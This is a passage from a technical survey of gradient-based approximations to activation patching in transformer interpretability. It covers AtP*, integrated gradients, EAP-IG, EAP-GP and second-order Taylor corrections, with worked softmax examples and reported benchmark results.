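Kramár and colleagues recommend different methods depending on the nodes and the number of prompt pairs.

| Nodes to attribute | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | Correction and GradDrop | Correction only |
| MLP neurons, after their activation function | GradDrop | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or windows of layers | Activation patching, by blocks if there are too many | Activation patching, by random subsets if there are too many |

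Neurons need no query-key correction because they do not feed directly into a softmax. The experimenters also took each neuron's value after its activation function, which removes one more nonlinearity from the estimate. They were less sure the estimate would work for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and a linear estimate may fail. There are far fewer layers than neurons, so it is often practical to patch them directly.

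When false positives matter, the AtP* paper recommends confirming the largest estimates with activation patching. It also provides a test that patches random subsets of nodes to put a statistical limit on the effects AtP* may have missed.

The evaluation of AtP* compared only ranks. It did not count false positives or check whether the top nodes were the ones researchers had identified by hand. The evidence therefore supports using AtP* to decide what to patch first, but not using it to report an effect size without patching.

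### Edge versions and later use

The correction can cover some paths from earlier layers if the analyst scores edges instead of nodes. For an edge into a query, the analyst passes the change in the earlier component's output through the later head's query matrix and computes the resulting change in every score. The analyst then computes the effect from the softmax and the gradients with respect to the attention weights, as for a patched query. For an edge into a key, the analyst uses the fast key method. This would give the edge from the S-Inhibition head to a name mover's query its own corrected estimate.

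The cost is much higher than for nodes. Plain edge attribution needs one dot product per edge at each token position, but the correction needs the score changes across the whole context. Kramár and colleagues calculate that, for edges into queries and keys, this multiplies the work by the smaller of

$$\frac{T + 1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_k\left(1 + \frac{T + 1}{2d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In Pythia-12B, $d_k$ is 128 and $d$ is 5,120, so the factor is 8 for a 15-token prompt and about 141 for one of 1,024 tokens.

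Their edge version also recomputes the activation functions of MLP neurons, for the same reason that it recomputes the softmax. It leaves out GradDrop because GradDrop would take a lot of computation, and because separate scores for the edges leaving a node can already reveal effects that cancel. They compared how much computation these variants need but did not test their accuracy.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extended edge attribution patching to distinguish between token positions. It also introduced a way to mark spans with similar meanings, so that an analyst can combine prompts of different lengths. The role of a query or key in a head depends on where it occurs, so averaging an edge's effect over all positions can hide the one position where the edge redirects attention.

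Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) later tested only the GradDrop half of AtP* in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They ranked MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B and patched the highest-ranked ones. They left the other estimates unchanged and measured the total remaining error as a share of the total true effect. On indirect object identification, this error was 1.292% with the plain ranking and 1.286% with the AtP* ranking. On two other tasks, the difference was at most 0.011 percentage points, and AtP* took between a third longer and twice as long.

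GradDrop had little room to improve the results in this test, because the plain ranking already recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects. The measure also adds up errors over thousands of neurons, so one missed node has little effect on it. The comparison doesn't test the query-key correction, because all the nodes were neurons. Zhang and Wang studied attention heads but left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works at a different level of detail. Neither paper therefore shows how much the correction helps in the newer models they studied.

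atp_star is a public PyTorch project based on the algorithm of Kramár and colleagues. Its task list includes the query-key correction, GradDrop, the fast method for keys, and separating the code from GPT-2. Anyone adapting it to another model should first check how that model shares keys between heads and whether its code stores the attention weights.

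## Averaging gradients along a path between two inputs

Activation patching moves an activation from its clean value to its noise value, while attribution patching uses only the slope at the clean value. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slopes at many points along the path between the two values. If the path leads out of saturation, some of these points lie where the softmax is steep, so the average includes the response that the starting slope misses.

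### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to explain a network's output from its input features. For a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates the need for averaging gradients with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The output changes by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero. The average gradient along the path is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

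The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. To prove it, let $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side gives $h(1) - h(0) = F(x) - F(x')$, so the attributions sum to this difference. This property is called completeness, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats it as what gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

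The path for estimating a patching effect runs from the clean value to the noise value. In the standard example, the first score falls from 6 to 0. The average slope over this path is 0.110, about 22 times the slope at the start, and multiplying it by the change in score, −6, gives the true effect of −0.662.

A computer has to replace the integral with a sum. With five equal steps and the gradient taken at the midpoint of each, the scores are 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6, and the slopes are 0.009, 0.028, 0.082, 0.187 and 0.249. The average slope is 0.111, so the estimated fall is 0.667. The last two points contribute nearly 80% of it.

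The method also works when a head is saturated at both ends of the path. Moving from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0) causes a fall of 0.993, which the gradients at the two ends miss. Averaging the gradients at five midpoints gives an estimated fall of 1.001. The estimate is close because the path passes through (3, 3, 0), where two positions share the attention.

When several scores change together, IG divides the joint effect among them. In the earlier example of attention self-repair, lowering the scores from (6, 6, 0) to (0, 0, 0) reduces the output by 0.332, and IG attributes half of that to each of the first two scores. Each half is much larger than the effect of lowering one of those scores alone, which is only 0.0012.

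This division depends on the path. A path that lowers the first score to 0 before lowering the second would assign 0.0012 to the first and 0.331 to the second, with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results fix the class of attribution methods and the path in advance, so the analyst still has to choose both.

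### The number and position of the steps

The sum can be badly wrong when the steep part of the softmax covers only a small part of the path. The next table gives the estimated fall in the first weight when its score drops to 0 and the other two scores stay at 0.

| Where the gradients are taken | Starting score 6 | Starting score 10 | Starting score 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean end only | 0.029 | 0.0009 | 0.000 |
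| Five equally spaced points, including the clean end | 0.521 | 0.415 | 0.030 |
| Five midpoints | 0.667 | 0.683 | 0.496 |
| Five equally spaced points, including the patched end | 0.782 | 0.859 | 1.363 |
| Twenty midpoints | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| True fall | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With a starting score of 30, the midpoints of five steps are 27, 21, 15, 9 and 3. The gradient is large only at the last midpoint, so the estimate of 0.496 comes almost entirely from that one gradient. If the sampled points include an endpoint, the result depends on which one. The clean end contributes nothing, but the patched end has a large gradient that counts for a fifth of the path, which makes the estimate twice the true value.

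*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called Expected Gradients, which takes the gradient at random points on the path. The average is correct over many draws, but a few draws can miss the steep part. On the path from 30 to 0, the slope exceeds 0.01 only in the last 18% of the distance, and five random points all miss that stretch 38% of the time.

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking whether the attributions add up to the measured difference in output, and adding steps if they don't. For the path from 30 to 0, the five-midpoint estimate would fail this check, since the attributions sum to 0.496 while the output falls by 0.667. A correct sum is weaker evidence when there are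 many features, because errors in individual attributions can cancel.

### What the path runs over

The calculations above vary the scores of one head directly. In a real model, averaging gradients along such a path would rarely be worth the computation. By completeness, the attributions for a single activation add up to its patching effect, which activation patching measures with one forward pass. Averaging gradients saves computation only when many components share the same path.

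**Input embeddings.** The path usually blends the token embeddings of the clean and noise prompts. Every activation in the model then changes along the path, and each step needs one forward and one backward pass for all components together. In the previous section's chain of two saturated heads, a path that moves the first head's score in five midpoint steps gives an estimate of −0.200. The true effect is −0.208, and the query-key correction gives −0.020 because it accounts for only the first softmax, while the averaged gradient accounts for both.

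An analyst can also interpolate one activation, or the activations of a layer, and recompute everything that follows. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for steering vectors, which are directions added to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour, in this case to make it refuse requests or stop refusing them. They raised the vector's strength from zero in ten steps, so one path was enough to score all the edges after that layer.

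Almost none of the highest-scoring edges led into queries or keys. This could be a false negative of the gradient method, but when Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores at their unsteered values in a second experiment, steering performance dropped by only 8.83% across three model families. The low scores for queries and keys therefore mostly reflect how steering works in these models, not a failure of the gradient.

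**Attention weights.** Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, multiply all the attention weights of a layer by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. If $A$ holds these weights and $A_h$ those of head $h$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. They approximate the integral with 20 steps. Halfway along the path, the weights of each query sum to one half, which no softmax could produce.

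This path does not pass through the softmax. In the standard example the output is linear in the weights, so the attribution equals $s_j g_j$, as it would with a single gradient. It has the same offset problem and assigns nothing to the queries and keys that set the weights. Averaging helps only with the computation after the head.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on BERT by removing the heads with the lowest attributions. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy on a dataset of sentence pairs was about 60%, compared with about 40% when they ranked heads by a single gradient times the weights. They judged the two methods competitive overall. The difference in accuracy may not come only from averaging along the path, because they scored each head by its largest attribution to any one weight, while the single-gradient method summed over all weights.

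*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues that the starting point of such a path is not a neutral state of the model, because other heads and the residual connections stay active. Interpolating between the clean and patched attention patterns avoids the impossible weights, since any blend of the two sums to one. But each patched query has its own pattern and would need its own path, so patching it directly takes less compute.

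The baseline determines what the attributions explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image or all-zero embeddings. For patching, the baseline is the noise prompt, which is real text.

### EAP-IG: path averaging for edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined IG with edge attribution patching (EAP), the linear estimate for connections between components. Their method, EAP-IG, keeps the difference in the early component's output and averages the gradient at the later component's input:

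$$\hat I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \big(e^{\text{noise}} - e^{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{noise}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{noise}})\big)}{\partial u}.$$

Here $x^{\text{clean}}$ and $x^{\text{noise}}$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. With $m = 5$, the gradients come from inputs that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. With $m = 1$, the only gradient comes from the clean prompt, so the method reduces to EAP.

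Flat activation functions were one motivation for EAP-IG, and the KL divergence was another. The KL divergence works as a metric for any task, but it makes every EAP score zero, as Syed and colleagues had pointed out. EAP-IG still gets nonzero gradients from the four blended inputs.

Hanna and colleagues judged each method by how faithful its circuits were. They ran GPT-2 small on clean prompts but gave every edge outside the circuit its noise activation. A score of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the full model's performance, and 0 means performance is no better than on the noise prompts.

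The benefit varied widely across six tasks. When the task was to predict a year later than a given one, EAP-IG's small circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's. When it was to name the country of a capital, EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful. On subject-verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. On indirect object identification, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while that of circuits based on activation patching soon exceeded 0.8.

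EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP, but its errors in predicting the patching effect of individual edges were generally only slightly smaller, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the patching results. Its scores did correlate more strongly with those results (above 0.8 on every task), and it tended to identify more of the top 50 edges. EAP-IG is therefore useful for choosing edges, but its scores are too inaccurate to report as effect sizes.

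Completeness applies to the embeddings, not to the edges, which is one reason for the errors. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, which is exact only if the activation changes evenly along the path. Suppose earlier layers make the first score in the standard example equal to $6\alpha^3$ when the input is a fraction $\alpha$ clean. For most of the path, the score stays low, where the slope is high, so the estimated fall is 1.07 instead of 0.662, even with infinitely many steps. Checking whether $m$ is large enough therefore requires summing the attributions of the token embeddings, not the edge scores.

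On the three tasks where Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps $m$, every value above 2 gave similar faithfulness, so a few steps were enough. They suggest that clean and noise prompts are much closer together than an image and a black baseline, and that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral.

Averaging only the gradients at the two endpoints did nearly as well as EAP-IG, which outperformed this average only on subject-verb agreement. For a single head, the size of the average is unreliable, and the average misses the effect if the head is saturated on both prompts. The good results on the other tasks suggest that few of their important edges had near-zero gradients at both endpoints, but the experiments did not measure this.

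Hanna and colleagues also tested a version by Marks and colleagues that interpolates activations one sublayer at a time. It found circuits of about the same quality, but each sublayer needed its own set of passes, so the number of passes grew with the depth of the model.

### EAP-GP: a path that follows the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path wastes steps where gradients are close to zero. For one edge on the indirect object task, they found such gradients over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method instead uses the model's gradients to determine the path.

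It starts at the clean activation. At each step, it computes how far the model's current output is from its output with the noise activation, and moves the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. If $G$ is the model's output and $\gamma_j$ the current point, then

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{d_j}{\lVert d_j \rVert}, \qquad d_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \big\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x^{\text{noise}}) \big\rVert^2.$$

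The edge score is again the total change in activation times the average gradient, now taken at these points. Dividing the gradient by its norm prevents small gradients from producing small steps, so the path can move even from a saturated start.

The table gives the faithfulness, as a percentage, of GPT-2 small circuits that keep 1% or 2.5% of the model's 32,491 edges. EAP-IG and EAP-GP both used five steps.

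| Task | EAP, 1% | EAP-IG, 1% | EAP-GP, 1% | EAP, 2.5% | EAP-IG, 2.5% | EAP-GP, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.1 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.0 | 13.8 | 36.7 | 75.9 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
| Gender bias | 80.0 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Country of a capital | 13.2 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 60.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Category of a word | 10.3 | 17.3 | 24.3 | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
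| Later year | 92.5 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

EAP-GP's advantage is large on subject-verb agreement and on naming a word's category, but small or absent on gender bias and later years. The later-year result is uncertain because EAP-GP leads by 99.8 to 97.6 in a separate comparison in the same paper, with 2.5% of edges kept. In GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP led by at most about three points on the indirect object task, and EAP-IG was slightly ahead at some circuit sizes. On word categories, EAP-GP still led by 14 points when the circuit kept 0.8% of the edges.

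On the indirect object task, EAP took 13 seconds, EAP-IG took 50 and EAP-GP took 233, so EAP-GP used nearly five times as much compute as EAP-IG. Giving EAP-IG more steps would be a fairer test, although Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that it would gain little from them.

Each step in EAP-GP has length one, however far away the noise activation is, so the path may not end there. If a score starts at 30, five steps take it only to 25, where the softmax is still almost flat. EAP-GP also multiplies every gradient by the same total difference, whereas a path integral would multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point. Completeness therefore no longer holds, and the evidence for EAP-GP comes from the circuits it finds. On two tasks, using more than five steps sometimes reduced faithfulness, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradient directions near the noise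 activation.

### Objections to path methods

A blend of two prompts' embeddings corresponds to no text, so the model may behave strangely on it. The attributions still sum to the right total, which depends only on the endpoints, but strange gradients along the path can change how that total is divided. The problem is smaller when the prompts differ by a single name, because only that token's embedding changes. It is greater with an all-zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge is not a valid input for a text model. Blending attention scores avoids this problem within the head, because any set of scores gives a proper attention pattern.

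Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that even exact patching effects vary strongly from one input to another. EAP and its successors add estimation noise, and small changes in the data or settings then lead to very different circuits. Using more steps along the path can't remove variation that is also present in exact patching. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting how stable the results are, which an analyst can measure by repeating the search on resampled prompts.

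*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without noise prompts, using the directions that their parameter gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads and EAP-IG's top ten all belonged to the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. But the method represents each head only by its value and output matrices, so it does not score the head's queries and keys.

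Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a more fundamental objection. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG has both properties. Suppose a user wants to decide from an attribution which of two ways the output responds to small changes in a feature, for example whether it rises or falls. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then in the worst case

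$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than random guessing. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the second is true.

The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes the function between there and the baseline. These changes can be chosen to give the feature any attribution, so two models that respond in opposite ways near the input can have the same attribution. In experiments on eight datasets, IG was almost always close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

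The theorem concerns small changes near the input, whereas activation patching measures the effect of replacing an activation with its noise value. For a single score, IG equals the difference between the two outputs, which is the patching effect, but it does not show the slope at points in between. The objection therefore applies to an analyst who concludes from a large attribution that a slight change in a score would matter, because in a saturated head it would not.

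With several components, a component's attribution no longer determines even the effect of patching that component alone, as in the self-repair example. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For circuit work, that means using path averages to choose candidate components, then patching them individually or together, depending on the question.

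Arora and colleagues respond to the theorem by training the ranking directly. Their method learns a score for each component so that, at every circuit size, the model keeps its behaviour when only the top-ranked components retain their original activations. They argue that the theorem does not apply because only the order of the scores matters and the method directly optimizes the task. The method is still closely related to path averaging, because after one step of plain gradient descent the learned scores equal, on average, integrated gradients with their mean subtracted, along a path weighted by how often training samples each circuit size.

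## Testing an estimate and correcting it with second derivatives

A gradient does not show how far its estimate is from the true patching effect. An experimenter can measure the error by running some real patches, or use second derivatives to estimate how far the metric curves away from its tangent.

### Patching the top candidates

The most direct check is to patch the highest-ranked components and replace their estimates with the measured effects. Running the patches in batches makes this fast. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 patches of attention heads in 14 seconds on the open model Qwen3-8B.

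The number of neurons to patch depends on the task. In the same paper, they patched the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B in order of estimated effect until the total remaining error in a layer averaged 1% of the total true effect. Subject-verb agreement required patching only 32 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. Indirect object identification required 2,416 and completing facts required 5,664, because many of the errors were in neurons with modest estimated effects.

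This still misses a saturated query near the bottom of the list. The measured effects can also hide interactions between components, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) warns. The paper describes activation patching as an estimate of each component's natural indirect effect, the part of a change in output that passes through that one component. If two keys can replace each other, patching each of them alone makes both seem unimportant.

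### Bounding the largest effect still missed

Kramár and colleagues designed a test for false negatives that patches many nodes at once.

1. Put each node into a random subset with a small probability $p$, independently of the others. In their experiments $p$ was 0.01 or 0.03.
2. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this with new subsets. For each node, subtract the mean effect of the subsets without it from the mean effect of the subsets with it.

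If effects are additive, this difference estimates the node's own effect, because all other nodes are equally likely to appear in both groups. Every run provides data on every node. With $p = 0.03$, 10,000 runs include each node about 300 times, however many nodes there are.

The next step is to rule out large effects among the nodes outside the top $K$. For one node, let $\bar\imath_+$ and $\bar\imath_-$ be the mean effects of the subsets with and without it, $s_+$ and $s_-$ the standard deviations, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ the numbers of subsets. The null hypothesis is that the node's true effect is at least $\theta$ in size, and the test statistic is

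$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar\imath_+ - \bar\imath_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/c_+ + s_-^2/c_-}}.$$

A large $t$ makes an effect of size $\theta$ implausible. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, converts $t$ into a p-value. The experimenter searches for the smallest $\theta$ that keeps the largest p-value among the remaining nodes below a chosen level, such as 0.01. At that level, $\theta$ is an upper bound with 99% confidence on the effect of any node outside the top $K$. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the claim holds only if every node passes the test.

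Kramár and colleagues applied the test in Pythia-12B to the nodes outside AtP*'s top 1,024. In a case with one large false negative, the bound fell to that node's true effect fairly early, while in a case without one, it kept falling as they added samples. The test saves the most computation when there are many prompt pairs, because each run can use a different pair, whereas patching the top nodes requires patching each one on every pair.

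The t-test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the measurements, as a safer but slower alternative. Interactions are a more serious problem. If patching two nodes together adds an extra effect $\sigma$ to the sum of their separate effects, the estimate for each node shifts by $p\sigma$. In the self-repair example with scores (6, 6, 0), lowering either high score changes the output by 0.0012, and lowering both changes it by 0.332. With $p = 0.03$, the expected estimate for each high score is 0.011, nine times its own effect. Here the interaction makes the estimate too large, but one with the opposite sign could hide a real effect.

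### Splitting the error in two

Zhang and Wang split the error of attribution patching into the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion and everything after it:

$$E = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}.$$

As before, $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at the clean activation. The constant $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the straight line from the clean activation to the patched one. Adding $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate leaves only the remainder $\Phi$.

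The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, so the code never has to build $H$. One backward pass computes the gradient and records the operations that produced it. The code then takes the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ and differentiates the result. Since $\delta$ is a constant, this derivative is $H\delta$, and its dot product with $\delta$ gives the quadratic term.

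Zhang and Wang describe computing one such product for all components together. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. However, a shared product mixes in interactions. The share of component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

and only the first term belongs to patching $i$ alone. Zhang and colleagues measured the others in Qwen3-8B on the indirect object task. With all 1,152 heads included, the square root of the summed squares of a head's interaction terms was typically 77 times as large as its own term.

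An exact second-order correction therefore needs a separate product for each component. When Zhang and colleagues timed them, one product took about as long as 15 real patches, partly because they ran the products one at a time and the patches in batches of 16.

When the change is too large for one quadratic step, Zhang and Wang divide it into $K$ equal steps. With $z_k = z^{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta$, the estimate is

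$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\, \nabla f(z_k)^\top \delta + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^\top H(z_k)\, \delta \right].$$

The remainder of each step is at most $L_3\lVert\delta/K\rVert^3/6$. Adding up $K$ of them gives

$$|E_K| \le \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6K^2},$$

so doubling the number of steps divides the bound by four. Integrated gradients with midpoints has the same rate and a bound four times smaller, with one backward pass per step instead of two.

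Each step after the first also needs a forward pass with the component partly patched. Like averaging gradients along a single component's path, this takes more compute than patching the component directly, but it can show where a linear estimate goes wrong.

### Results in language models

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on indirect object identification by swapping the names in the prompt. For fact completion and predicting a later year, they replaced one token with a random one. They measured the log probability of the correct next token.

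Their main measure, the top-5 relative error, covers the five components with the largest true effects. It is the mean absolute error of these five estimates divided by the range of the true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for attention heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
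| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

On the indirect object task, the correction removed most of the error in three of the four models shown. For example, it improved the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), which detects repeated names. The head's true effect was 0.765, but attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

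In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for the Taylor expansion to work. A third-order expansion also failed there. Taking several smaller steps reduced the error to below that of attribution patching.

The correction barely changed the errors on facts, and the quadratic approximation is probably not the main reason. With enough steps, both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients along a single head's path should approach the true patching effect. On Gemma-2-2B, they agreed with each other (40.66% and 40.57% error) but not with the measured effects. In Pythia-410M on the indirect object task, raising the number of integrated gradients steps from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error (17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35). So either the metric changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and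 the reference patches correspond to slightly different interventions.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to flag doubtful estimates. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the linear estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. If the remainder $\Phi$ is small, $\tilde R$ is close to the relative error $|E|/|\hat\Delta|$. A score of 0.1 then suggests an error of about 10%, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

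The score was tested on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see whether it detected relative errors above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all estimates and caught 89% of these large errors, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had one. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had a large error, compared with about 3% of those below the threshold. A low score was therefore a more reliable sign that an estimate had no large error than a high score was that it had one.

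Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the full improvement with a reported 28% of the computation. But the numerator of the score already contains the correction, so once the score is computed, applying the correction takes no extra computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch.

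### Second derivatives in a saturated head

Second derivatives are a weak remedy for saturation, as the standard example shows. When the output is a score's own attention weight $s$, the second derivative with respect to that score is $s(1-s)(1-2s)$. When the score falls from 6 to 0, the quadratic term is −0.087. Adding it to the linear estimate of −0.029 gives −0.117, but the true change is −0.662.

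All the derivatives are small at a saturated point, because the weight there is roughly $1 - 2e^{-a}$ and differentiating an exponential gives another exponential of the same size. No single derivative reflects much of the steep part of the curve. The cubic term is −0.172, so the terms of the series are still growing in magnitude where the second-order correction stops.

The next table compares four patches applied to the first score. The last column gives the relative error that the reliability score is supposed to predict.

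| First score | Linear estimate | One second-order step | Five steps | True change | Reliability score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 0 | −0.029 | −0.117 | −0.675 | −0.662 | 2.97 | 21.5 |
| 6 → 12 | +0.029 | −0.058 | +0.003 | +0.005 | 2.97 | 0.83 |
| 0 → 6 | +1.333 | +2.667 | +0.686 | +0.662 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.69 → 6.69 | +1.500 | +1.500 | +0.508 | +0.498 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

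Five steps work well here because the later ones start where the softmax is steep, but they can fail on a longer path. If the score falls from 30 to 0, the last of five steps starts at 6, and the total is again −0.117 instead of −0.667.

A single step can also make an estimate worse. When the score rises from 0 to 6, the quadratic term doubles a linear estimate that is already too large. The Taylor series in one score converges only for changes smaller than

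$$\sqrt{\Big(\log\frac{s}{1-s}\Big)^2 + \pi^2}.$$

This limit is 3.2 when all three scores are equal, so adding more terms cannot correct the estimate for a change of six units. When the first score is 6, the limit is 6.2, so patching that score to 0, a change of six units, is just within it.

For a single score, the reliability score simplifies to

$$\tilde R = \tfrac12\,|\delta|\,|1 - 2s|.$$

In a saturated head, $\tilde R$ is about half the size of the score change, whichever direction the score moves. Lowering the score from 6 to 0 moves two thirds of the attention and raising it from 6 to 12 moves half a percent, yet $\tilde R$ is 2.97 for both patches. The threshold of 0.3 would therefore flag both without distinguishing the one with the large effect. At a score of 0.69, the attention weight is one half and the second derivative is zero, so $\tilde R$ is zero even though the linear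 estimate for a score change of 6 is three times too large.

### Does the error arise locally or downstream?

Zhang and Wang criticize both AtP* and GIM, the altered backward rule from Edin and colleagues, for neglecting downstream error. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM's per-head errors were mostly larger than those of plain attribution patching.

Their main evidence, the curvature comparison for MLP neurons, has a flaw. Suppose a neuron receives an input $z$ and outputs $h = \varphi(z)$, and the metric is $M(h)$. By the chain rule,

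$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(h)\,\varphi''(z) + M''(h)\,\varphi'(z)^2.$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function and the second from everything downstream. However, their local correction was $\tfrac12\varphi''(z)\delta^2$, which omits the factor $M'(h)$ that measures how much the neuron affects the output. A neuron that barely affects the output therefore gets as large a correction as an important one with the same curvature. The errors above 750% show that this formula is bad, but they are weak evidence about local corrections that include the downstream gradient, as the query-key correction does.

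Their own measurements suggest that the local function matters a lot for neurons. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function gives the rest of the model the same new value, so the true effect is identical. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Most of the error in the pre-activation estimates must therefore come from linearizing the activation function. Computing that function exactly and linearizing the rest would reduce the error in Pythia-410M to about 4%, whereas one second-order step reduced it only to 11.7%.

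Queries and keys feed directly into the softmax, just as a neuron's pre-activation feeds into its activation function. Zhang and Wang did not test queries or keys. For attention, they patched head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax, so all the error arises downstream. The query-key correction was not designed for head outputs.

Their main comparison omits AtP*, but a smaller one on Pythia-410M includes their own implementation of it. That implementation reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and one second-order step reduced it to 1.0%. They say their implementation linearizes the softmax in the backward pass, while the published method recomputes the softmax exactly. Their version of GradDrop also differs from the original, which removes the gradient one layer at a time. The result is therefore not evidence about AtP* as Kramár and colleagues defined it.

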